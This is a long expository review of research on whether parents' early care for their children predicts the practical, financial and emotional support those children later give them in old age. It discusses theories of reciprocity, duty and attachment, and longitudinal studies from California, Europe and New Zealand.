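# Does Early Parental Care Predict Later Support from Adult Children?

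## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Filial support is the practical help, personal care, money or emotional support that adult children give their parents. It makes up a large part of the care that old people get. *Will your child take care of you in your old age?* (von Saenger, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that family care is about three times as common as formal care even in Sweden, where the state offers extensive services. Adult children give around half of that family care. Some parents get a lot of this help and others get almost none. One possible reason is early parental investment, meaning the affection, time, money and protection that a parent gives a child before the child is independent. Whether this investment matters bears on why adult children help, which could be to return what they received, out of duty, or because they feel close to the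 parent.

Suppose two widows of 80 both have bad hips and no driving licence, and each has one daughter who lives half an hour away. One daughter remembers a mother who listened to her, while the other remembers a cold one. A researcher can count lifts to find out whether the first widow is more likely to be driven to the doctor. It is harder to tell whether the listening caused any difference, because nobody can observe what the same daughter would have done after a colder childhood. All the evidence on cause therefore comes from substitutes for that comparison.

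### Kinds of investment and kinds of support

Parents who invest in a child in one way don't always invest in others. A father can pay for university and never ask his son about his life. A mother who works two jobs may be very affectionate but hardly ever home. Researchers also need to measure the absence of harm separately from affection, shared time and money, because a parent can be fond of a child and still hit him. A researcher who measures school fees will rank these families differently from one who measures affection.

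Support also takes different forms. In *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal?*, Hämäläinen and Arpino examine four: emotional support, practical help, financial aid and personal care such as bathing. They point out that within families money flows mostly from old to young, while help with household tasks more often flows from young to old. A daughter whose parents paid her rent may therefore return the help by cleaning their gutters, and a study that measured only money given to parents would miss it.

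Four kinds of investment and four kinds of support make sixteen pairs, and a result for one pair may not hold for another. An adult child can send money from anywhere but has to be nearby to give personal care. A well-off parent doesn't need money but may badly want phone calls. Childhood affection could plausibly lead to many phone calls without affecting who helps the parent bathe.

The choice of outcome can matter a great deal, as the Swedish data show. In 2011 interviewers asked parents aged 76 and over, all of whom received some kind of care, which of their children helped and with what. Von Saenger and colleagues analysed a sample of 481 parents and 1,164 children. Daughters were only slightly more likely than sons to give at least one kind of help (about 36 percent against 33 percent), but much more likely to give three or more kinds (5 percent against 1 percent).

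### How common support is, and what ordinarily predicts it

In the United States, 24 percent of adults with a parent aged 65 or over consider themselves that parent's caregiver, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 adults in September 2025 (Parker, 2026, *Family Caregiving in an Aging America*). Among these caregivers, 52 percent regularly do errands, housework or repairs, and 16 percent regularly help with personal care such as bathing or dressing. This means that only about 4 percent of adults with a parent aged 65 or over consider themselves caregivers and regularly help that parent with personal care.

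Adult children who help a parent, such as a son who mows his mother's lawn, may not call themselves caregivers. Reported rates of help are higher when interviewers ask about specific tasks and when the parent is unwell. *Support for Older Parents in Need in Europe* (Cohen, Shiovitz-Ezra and Erlich, 2023) used a large survey of people aged 50 and over in Europe and Israel and included only those who described a parent's health as fair or poor. Of these, 37 percent had helped their mother in the past year with personal care or with tasks such as shopping and transport, and 29 percent had helped their father. In the Swedish sample, about a third of the children helped.

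The parent's need is an obvious predictor of support. In Parker's survey, 31 percent of adults with a parent aged 75 or over were caregivers, compared with 16 percent of those whose parent was between 65 and 74. Need also depends on whether the parent lives alone. Swedish parents who lived alone got help from 43 percent of their children, while those who lived with someone got it from 25 percent. Distance matters at least as much. Among Swedish children, 49 percent of those who lived within 20 kilometres of their parent helped, compared with 13 percent of those who lived more than 100 kilometres away.

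The evidence on the child's means is less clear. Cohen and colleagues found that people who could more easily make ends meet were more likely to help a parent. In Parker's figures, however, 39 percent of lower-income adults were caregivers, compared with 16 percent of upper-income adults. These results may not conflict, because Parker's income split also includes people who look after an ageing spouse or partner, and better-off families may buy care that poorer ones have to provide themselves. Still, it would be rash to assume that money affects support in the same direction everywhere.

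Cohen and colleagues, like many researchers in this field, report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a predictor rises by one step, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

Suppose that 40 percent of a group of children help their mothers, a round number assumed for illustration. The odds of helping are then 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Cohen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.30 for a mother's understanding in childhood, which would raise the odds to 0.67 × 1.30, or about 0.87. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a chance, and 0.87 / 1.87 is about 46 percent. The chance of helping has risen by about 16 percent of its original value, so an odds ratio of 1.30 does not mean "30 percent more likely" here.

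The same conversion applied to the ordinary predictors of help to a mother, again from an assumed 40 percent, gives a scale for judging other effects. The odds ratios are those of Cohen and colleagues, before they added anything about the relationship with the mother:

| Difference between two children | Odds ratio | Chance of helping, up from 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A daughter instead of a son | 2.15 | 59% |
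| Lives one step nearer, on a five-step scale | 1.68 | 53% |
| Finds it one step easier to make ends meet, on a four-step scale | 1.21 | 45% |

An odds ratio applies to one step on a scale, so its meaning depends on the size of the step. Going from son to daughter is a single step, while a question with four possible answers has three steps from bottom to top. If each step multiplies the odds by 1.30, the full range multiplies them by 1.30³, or about 2.2, and the chance goes from 40 percent to 59 percent, the same increase as for a daughter instead of a son. A modest odds ratio per step can therefore describe a large gap between the extremes if the steps are equal, as the statistical model assumes.

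### Other explanations for the same association

Suppose researchers find that the children of warm parents help more. The warmth may have caused the help, but several other things would produce the same pattern:

- Parents and children share genes. A patient, sociable mother may pass on some of the makings of her temperament, and a patient, sociable daughter might help her whatever her childhood had been like.
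- Children affect how their parents treat them. An easy child draws warmer parenting, and easy children may grow into helpful adults. The mother's warmth would then be a result of the trait that later produces the help.
- Family income can act on both ends. Parents with money may have more time and fewer worries while the children are small, and their children may later have more to give.
- Children of warm parents may live closer, for reasons that have nothing to do with warmth, such as the kind of work they do.
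- An adult who is content, or who gets on well with her mother now, may remember a warmer childhood than she had.

The usual remedy is to measure the rival explanation and compare people who are alike on it. Von Saenger and colleagues provide an example, though their study is about social class rather than childhood. Children in non-manual jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to help than children in manual jobs. But children in manual jobs also lived nearer to their parents. Once the researchers took account of distance and the parents' circumstances, the gap shrank to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute most of the original gap to distance.

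The same adjustment for distance is harder to interpret with childhood warmth. A daughter may live near her mother because they have always got on, and distance is then part of how warmth leads to help. Holding it constant would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If she lives nearby because the local hospital hired her, distance is a nuisance variable and the researcher should hold it constant. A researcher can't distinguish these two cases using a survey that records only kilometres. People also move closer when they expect a parent to need care soon.

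A more basic limit is that adjustment only works for things that someone measured, and few family surveys measure genes or record what the child was like at two. Comparing brothers and sisters solves part of this problem, since they mostly share a family income and a set of parents, but siblings differ in temperament, and full siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people. A within-person comparison, which follows one person over time, removes everything about that person that stays fixed, including genes. But a person's childhood is also fixed by the time she is 40, so the method can test whether help that parents give to a grown child brings help back, but can't directly test the effect of how they treated her when she was six.

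No single rival explanation on the list captures one further possibility. Hämäläinen and Arpino note that families with good relationships and a strong commitment to helping one another may support each other reliably even if earlier help has no causal effect on later help. Parents in such families would give a lot and later receive a lot.

### Records and memories

Memory, the last item on the list, raises a measurement problem. A prospective measure is a record of parenting made at the time, before anyone knows the outcome, such as notes from a home visit or a child-protection file. A retrospective report is an adult's later memory of how a parent treated them. Linking a prospective record from early childhood to the care a parent receives at 80 takes about half a century, whereas an adult can answer a questionnaire about the past in ten minutes.

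Childhood records and adults' later reports of abuse and neglect identify largely different people. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies with 25,471 participants. On average, 52 percent of people with recorded maltreatment did not report it later, and 56 percent of those who reported it had no matching record. The two measures agreed for 76 percent of people, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most people have neither a record nor a memory of maltreatment. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

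Part of the trouble may lie in the questionnaires. Nivison, Filetti and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, instead used the Adult Attachment Interview, a long conversation about childhood, with people whom researchers had followed from birth. Agreement between the interviews and the assessments made during childhood reached a kappa of 0.56. Maltreatment is also an extreme case, because families have reasons to hide it and adults have reasons not to mention it. Those reasons may apply much less to whether a mother was a good listener. The evidence on memories of ordinary parenting is more encouraging. *Parent–child relationships and offspring's positive mental wellbeing*, which relied on memories collected at age 43, cites evidence that twins and other siblings agree well on how caring and how controlling their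 parents were, and that such memories correlate with records from childhood. The correlation with records is more reassuring, since siblings could agree because they have spent years telling each other the same story.

Random forgetting would mostly weaken an association, but errors related to the adult's present life can create one. Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psycho‐social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, looked for such errors among British twins born in 1994 and 1995. Researchers had visited the twins at home when they were between 5 and 12, and at 18 the twins answered a questionnaire about the same years. Of 152 with a record of severe maltreatment, 110 did not report it. These 110 had more social support, felt less lonely and were less often depressed than the 42 who did. People whose lives are going well may remember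 their childhoods as less harsh, but the results fit equally well with the idea that people who remember maltreatment become lonelier and more depressed. The group that reported maltreatment was also small.

Experiments give firmer evidence about the direction of causation. In *Changing Current Appraisals of Mothers Leads to Changes in Childhood Memories*, Patihis, Cruz and Herrera (2019) had adults re-evaluate their mothers and then asked how much love they had felt for their mothers in childhood. The re-evaluation changed how much love they remembered feeling, and the difference lasted four weeks.

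This matters for filial support in particular because caring for a parent can change the relationship. In Parker's survey, 56 percent of those who regularly helped an ageing parent said it had been good for the relationship, and 16 percent said it had been bad. A daughter who has grown closer to her mother over two years of hospital visits may well remember a kinder childhood than she would have described before the visits. This could produce an association between remembered warmth and help even if none of the parents had been warm. Asking about childhood before the parent needs any care would prevent this, but mood and everything else that has happened between mother and daughter since childhood would still affect the answers.

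Records also have gaps. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, 180 of the twins reported at 18 that they had been severely maltreated, but the home visits had picked up only 42 of them. Those without a record tended to come from homes with less domestic violence, where the researchers suggest visitors may have been less alert to other signs. For some purposes, memory is also the better measure. If a grown son decides how much to help his father by thinking about how his father treated him, his decision depends on the treatment he remembers, even if a visitor's notes from forty years ago describe it differently.

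## Why a grown child might repay: exchange, obligation and affection

Exchange theories predict that adult children will help their parents according to how their parents treated them. Other theories explain this help by different motives, such as a sense of duty or the parent's need, and in some of them childhood treatment plays no role. If most adult children act on motives unrelated to how they were raised, early parental care will predict later support poorly, even if researchers measure that care well.

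The theories come from several fields. *Gender, parent-child relations and normative obligations* reports that research on families has concentrated on childhood and old age, and that different disciplines have done most of it. Only attachment theory starts from how parents treat small children. Most of the other theories start from money, favours or norms, so their implications for early care, such as whether a mother listened to her six-year-old, are harder to see.

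### Help as repayment

Social exchange theory assumes that people give because they expect something back. Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reciprocity between family generations in Germany* that what each side gives may be uneven at any given moment as long as it balances over time. Hämäläinen and Arpino see timing as the core of reciprocity, with help given first and returned after a gap that may be short or very long.

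The gap between receiving a parent's support and returning it is usually long. Kalmijn (2018), in *The Effects of Ageing on Intergenerational Support Exchange*, counted only support that takes time and effort, not money, and found that the balance shifts in the parents' favour when they are about 75 or 76. A daughter born when her mother was 30 would be about 45 before she gave more of this support than she received.

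The psychologist Toni Antonucci called this arrangement a "support bank". She described what parents give their children as "longer term deposits [that] can be drawn on in future times of need" (quoted in Toyoshima and Nakahara, 2021, *The Effects of Familial Social Support Relationships on Identity Meaning*). Parents don't expect the same amount back, whereas husbands and wives tend to expect an even exchange and to find an uneven one unpleasant.

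Parents may not think of the support they give as a deposit in a support bank. Toyoshima and Nakahara surveyed 355 people over 60 in Osaka, all recruited through an employment centre for older people. Those who gave their children more support thought better of themselves as parents, while support received from children had no clear link with how they saw themselves. The survey can't show which came first, but the association fits the idea that parents give because they like being the kind of parent who gives. The support bank could still work in that case, since children can repay support that their parents didn't intend as an investment.

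Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues (2002), in *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course*, distinguish two ways in which giving to children might lead to support later. Suppose one of two mothers gave her teenage children far more time and money than the other did. If her gifts work as an investment, she gets more help than the other mother in every later year, including the years when both are well. If they work as insurance, the two mothers get about the same help until they become frail or very old, when the generous one starts to get more. The study compares both models with a third possibility, that children help for altruistic or other reasons unrelated to earlier gifts. If children simply respond to need, help increases by the same amount for both mothers when they become frail.

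A study of healthy parents aged 65 could therefore miss an insurance effect completely. A study of only frail parents could find that children repay early care without showing which model explains it, because both predict a return when a parent's health starts to fail. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* (2025), an American analysis of what children do at that point, reports overall support for reciprocity, which is consistent with both models.

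### The final-period problem

The bank comparison leaves out enforcement. A bank pays out because the depositor can take it to court, but parents mostly can't do that to their children, and no court can order a child to keep in touch. Hämäläinen and colleagues note a partial exception in Germany, where the law obliges children to support a parent in financial need, though the authorities usually invoke it only over payments for care services.

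Suppose a mother and her daughter each care only about their own comfort. Each year, each can do the other a favour that takes 1 unit of comfort from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver's. If there were only one year, neither would do the favour, because each would be better off by 1 if she didn't, whatever the other did.

Suppose a mother and daughter can exchange favours over several years, and each will stop for good once the other fails to return one. A daughter who keeps returning favours gains 2 a year (the 3 she receives minus the 1 she gives up). A daughter who takes her mother's favour and gives nothing back gains 3 this year and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another such year is always p, returning favours is worth 2/(1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 whenever p is above one third. So even two selfish people will cooperate if they think the arrangement will probably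 continue.

If the mother then has a stroke, she can no longer babysit or lend money, so she has nothing to withhold. Helping her still lowers the daughter's payoff by 1 and now brings nothing back. The mother's decades of favours don't change this, because the daughter has already had the benefit of them. A selfish daughter therefore stops helping just when her mother needs her most. This is the final-period problem, in which a self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate once the other can no longer reward or punish them.

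If a mother and daughter both know in advance when their exchange will end, neither has a selfish reason to help at any point. The mother can see that a favour in her last healthy year won't secure any help afterwards, so she has no selfish reason to do it. The daughter foresees this and has no reason to help the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Silverstein (2012), in *Beyond solidarity, reciprocity and altruism*, expects cooperation to be possible when the end date is unknown, as it is in real families. Even then, a child who has cooperated all her life would do best for herself by deserting her parents at the end.

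Many children don't desert their parents, including the roughly one-third who were helping in the Swedish sample. Either these children still have something to gain or lose, or they are less selfish than the daughter in the example.

Grown children who stop helping a parent might lose an inheritance. *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) models a parent who holds wealth she can bequeath and makes each heir's share depend on how that heir behaves. A will solves the final-period problem because it pays out after the parent dies, so a daughter who stops visiting after her mother's stroke can still lose the house.

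The threat works only if the mother still has wealth to leave. Giving away her house at 70 would end her leverage, and so would turning her savings into an annuity, which pays an income for life and leaves nothing behind. She also needs somebody else to leave the money to, so the threat is less believable to an only child. Dementia may take away her legal capacity to change her will at a time when she needs a great deal of care. Finally, the daughter has to believe that her mother would carry out the threat.

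On this theory, a child's help depends on the wealth a parent can still redirect. A father who spent his savings on his son's education has less to leave, so generosity in the early years could reduce the help he gets later. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that their evidence "strongly suggests" that parents often use bequests as payment, whereas Silverstein calls the evidence mixed.

Adult children might also help their parents because their own children are watching. In *Intergenerational Transfers and the Demonstration Effect*, Cox and Stark propose that parents who want support in old age have a reason to help the grandparents while the children are there to see it. The daughter of the stroke patient would then have a selfish reason to carry on, which a childless daughter would lack. Her mother can no longer reward her, but her own ten-year-old may one day treat her as she treats her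 mother now. Under this explanation, the important early experience is seeing a parent help the grandparents, not being treated well by that parent. A cold father who drove his own mother to church every Sunday would have set a better example than a loving father who never visited his. Silverstein cites research on French families that found more evidence of children continuing a family habit than of parents helping in order to set an example.

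### Duty that parents teach

Parents with no money to leave may still get help from children who feel filial obligation, the belief that grown children ought to help their parents, whatever the parents did for them. Silverstein calls the stock of internalised norms behind this belief moral capital, and distinguishes it from social capital, the goodwill that people build up by investing in a relationship. An attentive parent builds up goodwill, but gratitude alone may not bring help decades later. The support bank may therefore also depend on a norm, the child's moral commitment to return the care she received.

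A norm solves the final-period problem because it makes desertion unpleasant in itself. A daughter who was taught her duty will feel guilty if she abandons her mother, whatever her mother can still do. Silverstein reports that the economist Gary Becker, in a 1991 book, judged training children in duty to be less efficient than using money as leverage. Becker changed his emphasis in his Nobel lecture, published in 1993, where he suggested that parents may try to instil "guilt, obligation, duty, and filial love" that commit children to helping them later.

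Moral capital complicates the idea that good parents get more help. Silverstein argues that a "bad" parent, who invested little in her children, may rely entirely on the sense of duty she taught them. Her children would then help even if the relationship had always been strained. Of the two widows with bad hips, the cold one might get a lift to the doctor as often as the one who listened.

Parents teach duty by example and by talking about it. They can also teach it indirectly, through their influence over a child's school, religious life and friends. Silverstein calls this an investment, comparable to paying for education. But teaching duty is different from giving affection, time, money or protection, and a stern father may do a lot of it. The two could still go together, since a child may be more willing to take on the values of a parent she likes. Warmth would then lead to help by strengthening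 the child's sense of duty.

Teaching children filial duty doesn't guarantee that they will help later. The norms may weaken over decades without use, and parent and child may come to remember differently what the parent once did. Children who believe in filial duty don't always plan to act on it, and some count on a brother or sister to help instead. Silverstein suggests that parents respond by concentrating their efforts on the child who seems most likely to absorb the lesson, in effect preparing a future caregiver. If so, children from the same home could feel quite different amounts of obligation.

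### Closeness, need and kinship

A daughter may also help because she can't bear to see her mother struggle. Attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed, offers an explanation for that feeling. Infants bond strongly with their caregivers and seek them out when frightened or ill. They learn to expect comfort if a caregiver responds reliably, but may become clinging or distant if not.

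The psychologist Victor Cicirelli extended this to the care of old parents. He argued that the bond lasts into middle age, maintained by visits and phone calls as it was by physical closeness in infancy. When a parent becomes frail, the adult child faces losing someone she is attached to, and she helps in order to protect that person. On this account the final-period problem doesn't arise, because the child wants her parent's survival and comfort for their own sake.

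Attachment theory links early warmth to later help most directly, but the link is weaker than it first appears. Infants also become attached to harsh or unreliable caregivers, so the theory doesn't imply that badly treated children will abandon their parents. And a daughter's closeness to her mother at 50 may depend more on the past ten years of their relationship than on the first ten.

Economists and sociologists who write about altruism in families usually don't address where the feeling comes from. Silverstein explains that they define altruism as giving to those who need it most and can least repay it, so a poor, sick parent should get more help than a rich, healthy one, whatever either did in the past. Researchers seldom measure altruism directly. They infer it when somebody gives and gets nothing visible in return, but a survey can easily miss rewards such as a promise of the house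 or a sister's approval. The giver may also enjoy giving, which the economist James Andreoni called a "warm glow". Silverstein thinks this glow could grow with moral capital and also depend on attachment, so researchers couldn't tell from a child's pleasure in helping which of the two caused it.

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect parents and children to keep little track of who has helped whom. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, proposed in 1964, holds that natural selection favours help to relatives because they carry copies of the helper's genes. Robert Trivers added reciprocal altruism to explain help between people who aren't closely related. Such help benefits the helper if the other person returns it, and feelings such as gratitude and guilt encourage both sides to reciprocate. Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that the closer the relationship, the less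 people should insist on repayment. They cite studies in which people expected friends to reciprocate more than close kin. Their own within-person comparison, in which most links between help received and help given disappeared, also fits this conclusion, although the parents were only about 60 on average.

Kin selection explains help to children much better than help to old parents. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours an act when r × B is greater than C, where r is the relatedness between the two, B is the gain in the recipient's reproduction and C is the loss in the helper's. For a mother and daughter, r is one half. But an 80-year-old woman will have no more children, so unless she helps to raise grandchildren, B is close to zero and r × B is too small to outweigh any real loss to her daughter. Silverstein makes the same objection and concludes that help to old parents needs a purely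 social explanation. That may go too far. Hämäläinen and colleagues point out that people don't consciously calculate their genetic interests but follow emotions that tended to serve those interests. A bond that evolved because it kept infants alive could easily last long after it stopped bringing any genetic benefit.

### Different motives, same correlation

An inequality can put these motives side by side. It is a simplification made for illustration, and none of the researchers above proposed it. A child helps when

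(weight on the parent's welfare × benefit to the parent) + discomfort of breaking a duty + expected return > cost

The product in brackets stands for affection, and "expected return" covers inheritance and any future favours. The discomfort term has to cover both filial obligation, which applies whatever the parent did, and the duty to repay a past favour. Repayment belongs in this term because a favour already received offers no further gain, so only the feeling that one ought to return it can motivate repayment.

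Suppose a mother needs a lift to hospital every week. The lifts are worth 20 to her and cost her daughter 10. The table compares a daughter who had a cold childhood with three who had warm ones, where the warmth worked in a different way each time:

| Daughter | Affection | Duty | Expected return | Total | Does she drive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold childhood | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | No |
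| Warm childhood, feels closer to her mother | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Warm childhood, feels she owes her mother | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 7 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Warm childhood, generous mother has promised her the flat | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | Yes |

A survey of these four families would show a perfect correlation between warmth and help, but not which motive was behind the help. Motives are even harder to separate in real families, because they strengthen one another. Silverstein cites findings that parents' gifts of time and money tend to strengthen both attachment and filial norms. Help given out of love or duty can then look like repayment of a debt.

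To tell the motives apart, a researcher needs a change that affects one motive but not the others. For example, if the mother sells her flat and buys an annuity, the daughter who expected to inherit it stops driving her, while the other two with warm childhoods keep doing so.

Childhood warmth changes whether a daughter helps only when her mother's need is moderate, even though its effect on the daughter's feelings is the same at every level of need. Suppose the lifts become worth 40 to the mother, while the burden on her daughter stays the same. The total is then 17 for the daughter who feels closer and 13 for the one with the cold childhood, so both drive. If the lifts are worth only 10, the totals are 8 and 7, and neither drives. In practice, the burden also grows with need, since bathing someone is harder than driving her, and this would shift the range in which warmth makes a difference.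 A weak correlation between warmth and help among very sick parents, or among very healthy ones, therefore wouldn't show that affection doesn't matter.

If each theory described the only motive at work, support would depend on the following:

| Theory | Early treatment of the child? | The parent's need? | An expected inheritance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support bank as investment | Yes | No | No |
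| Support bank as insurance | Yes, once the parent is frail or very old | Yes, if the parent gave earlier | No |
| Strategic bequest | Only through the wealth that remains | No | Yes |
| Demonstration effect | No, but on how the parent treated the grandparents | No | No |
| Moral capital | No, but on whether the parent taught duty | Yes | No |
| Attachment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Altruism | No | Yes | No |
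| Kin selection | No | Only if the help benefits shared genes | No |

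## Studies that followed families for decades

The Longitudinal Study of Generations records what parents did for their children and, many years later, what those children did for them. Researchers need both records to test whether parents get back what they gave. The University of Southern California first surveyed the families in 1971 and has surveyed them repeatedly since.

Silverstein and colleagues (2002) used six waves of this survey to test the investment and insurance models. Their sample was the 501 children who had answered in 1971 and still had at least one living parent in 1985. Fyrand (2010), in *Reciprocity*, a review of research on give and take in old people's relationships, counts 416 mother-child pairs and 317 father-child pairs among these Californian families. The 1971 answers covered affection, shared activities and money. The researchers compared them with the support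 that the children, by then middle-aged, gave their parents between 1985 and 1997, which included lifts, money and emotional support. The answers about affection came at least 14 years before this support, so they can't reflect anything that happened once the parents were getting it.

### Returns on time, money and affection

The 2002 study used growth-curve models. Such a model fits a line to each child's support over the years. The height of the line is how much support the child gives on average, and the slope is how fast that support grows. The researchers can then test whether children who received more in 1971 have higher lines or steeper ones. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented to show the difference:

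| Child | 1985 | 1991 | 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received little of anything in 1971 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Higher line | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Steeper line | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The investment model predicts a higher line, while the insurance model predicts a steeper one as the parents age.

Children who had spent more time doing things with their mothers and fathers in 1971 gave them more support on average. Support grew faster among children who had received more money. Hämäläinen and colleagues, who reviewed the study, describe the result for money as one about fathers.

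Affection was associated with more support when the mother was in poor health, which is consistent with affection acting as insurance against illness. Silverstein and colleagues suggest that this pattern appeared with mothers because children feel a stronger moral obligation to them.

These results fit the theories well, but perhaps partly because there were so many possible associations. With three kinds of transfer, two parents, and a possible effect of each transfer on either the height or the slope, there were 12, not counting any that involved the parent's health. If early treatment made no difference, 12 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce an average of 0.6 false positives. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain any single part of it.

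Shared activities are also a doubtful measure of what parents gave. The researchers used them as a stand-in for parents' time, but children give their time too. A young man who goes fishing with his father may simply like his father's company, and may still like it twenty years later.

Support was above zero and rising even among children who had received none of these transfers in 1971. Silverstein and colleagues count this as evidence for altruism or some other motive that doesn't depend on past favours. But support would be expected to rise with ageing alone because, as Kalmijn notes, older parents have more health problems and fewer friends, may lose a partner, and are less able to do things for others. Also, "no early transfers" only means none in one survey. The parents had presumably fed and housed these children for most of two decades, and a child could feel indebted for that.

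### The same families fifty years on

Silverstein, Lakomý and colleagues (2025), in *Social exchange in intergenerational relationships over the family life course*, went back to 470 of the study's baby-boom children and looked at support to their mothers in five waves between 1997 and 2021–22. They separated practical support from social and emotional support, and tested four kinds of reciprocity:

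- Direct reciprocity means that a child returns what she herself received. Children who had received money from their parents gave more support of both types.
- Indirect reciprocity means that a child repays a mother for what the mother did for someone else, here her own parents. Children of mothers who had helped the grandparents gave more social and emotional support.
- Contingent reciprocity means that the return depends on need, as with insurance. Earlier money brought a larger return in practical support when the mother was more vulnerable.
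- Anticipatory reciprocity means that a child helps in the hope of an inheritance. The researchers found little evidence for it.

The result for indirect reciprocity fits Cox and Stark's demonstration effect, though only for company and comfort. But a mother who looked after her own parents may also be a warm person whom her children like to visit, whether or not they saw her give that care.

The weak result for inheritance counts against the strategic bequest theory, but it isn't a direct test, because the researchers looked at whether parents intended to leave a bequest, not whether those parents would change the will if a child stopped helping. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, which studied different American families, also found that being named in a parent's will did not predict help.

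Money from parents was a good predictor of later support from children in both Californian analyses. Silverstein and colleagues think this is because it helps children through the economic difficulties of adulthood. Because both analyses used the same survey, their agreement shows that the pattern lasted over time in one group of families, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern would appear in another.

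A third analysis of these families, Parrott and Bengtson's (1999) *The effects of earlier intergenerational affection, normative expectations, and family conflict*, concerns feelings more than transfers. It compared 680 parent–child pairs in 1988 and 1991. Pairs with a history of affection were more likely to help each other, in both directions, and their exchanges were more even. Earlier conflict made no difference to help, which suggests that parents and children who quarrel don't necessarily withdraw support, at least over three years.

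Parrott and Bengtson also found that a strong sense of family obligation in the earlier survey was related to exchanges with fathers but not with mothers. In exchanges motivated by duty, the children gave much more than they received. This fits Silverstein's idea of moral capital.

### Where the panels disagree

*Dynamics of Family Exchanges* uses data from 1998 to 2018 from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey. It examines parents and children when a parent first develops health limitations. Children were more likely to help if the parent had given them money or lived with them. They were no more likely to help if the parent had looked after the grandchildren.

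Hämäläinen and colleagues summarise two European studies with different results. In the Netherlands, Geurts and colleagues (2012) studied older parents whose adult children had young children of their own. Parents who had often looked after a son's children got more practical and emotional support from that son about 13 years later. Parents who had done the same for a daughter got no more support from her than other parents got from their daughters. One possible reason is that daughters help more anyway, so earlier childcare has less effect on how much they help. Parents who gave emotional support received support in return from both sons and daughters.

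In Britain, Evandrou and colleagues (2018) used two waves of a survey and found almost the reverse for emotional support. Emotional support and money from parents did not predict whether children later helped with housework, transport or money, but help with accommodation and childcare did. No form of earlier help predicted whether children later provided personal care, the support that very frail parents most need. However, personal care is less common, and a survey with few cases can easily miss a modest association.

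| What the parent gave earlier | Predicted more support later | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Silverstein and colleagues (2002); Silverstein and colleagues (2025); *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, earlier cohorts | Evandrou and colleagues; *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, recent cohorts |
| A home | Evandrou and colleagues; *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, earlier cohorts | *Dynamics of Family Exchanges*, recent cohorts |
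| Childcare | Geurts and colleagues, sons; Evandrou and colleagues | Geurts and colleagues, daughters; *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* |
| Affection or emotional support | Silverstein and colleagues (2002), mothers in poor health; Parrott and Bengtson; Geurts and colleagues | Evandrou and colleagues |

Every row of the table has at least one null result. Hämäläinen and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the people studied, the countries and the methods. They also note that none of the earlier panel studies compared the same person at different times. Those studies therefore couldn't distinguish adult children who help their parents in return for earlier care from families whose members all tend to help each other.

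The change between cohorts is the hardest finding to explain by reciprocity. In the Health and Retirement Study, parents who had given their children money or lived with them received more support later, but this link disappeared among more recent cohorts. Perhaps children feel less obliged to repay help that has become common. A daughter whose friends all got help with the rent, for example, may not see her own parents' help as a favour. It may also be that more of the children who now stay at home do so because they are in difficulty, and will have little to give later.

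The apparent decline in reciprocity among recent cohorts could also be an effect of age. A survey that stops in 2018 can include people from these cohorts only if their health had failed by then, and many would have been fairly young when it did. Younger parents are more likely to have a husband or wife who can help, which leaves less for their children to do, regardless of what the children once received. It will be hard to tell the two explanations apart until the recent cohorts reach their eighties. In the Californian follow-up, money still predicted support in waves up to 2021–22, but that study can't settle the question because it followed only one generation of children.

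### How early is "early"?

None of these studies measured how parents treated young children. In the 1971 survey, the children were adolescents or young adults. In the Dutch study, they were already parents themselves, and help with childcare or rent is help given to adult children. "Early" care in this research means care that came before the support, sometimes by only a few years.

Other writers tend to lose this distinction when they describe the results. Fyrand, for example, says the 2002 study showed that children's motivation is rooted in "earlier childhood experiences with their parents". But a mother who was devoted to her toddler and fell out with him at 17 would count in that study as having given little affection.

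Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have come closest to filling the gap by following 1,037 children born there between April 1972 and March 1973. *Intergenerational Relationships in Young Adulthood and Their Life Course, Mental Health* (Belsky, Jaffee and colleagues, 2003) related these children's family life at 13 and 15 to their relationships with their parents at 26. The mothers described how close, open and quarrelsome the family was, and the adolescents reported how much they trusted their parents and could talk to them. When the children were 26, they and their parents answered questions about how close they felt, how much they quarrelled, how often they were in touch and how much they helped each other.

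The researchers report standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when the predictor differs by one standard deviation. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. Good family relations in adolescence had a coefficient of 0.26 for closeness to the mother at age 26 and 0.21 for closeness to the father. For contact and help, the coefficients were only 0.08 with mothers and 0.11 with fathers.

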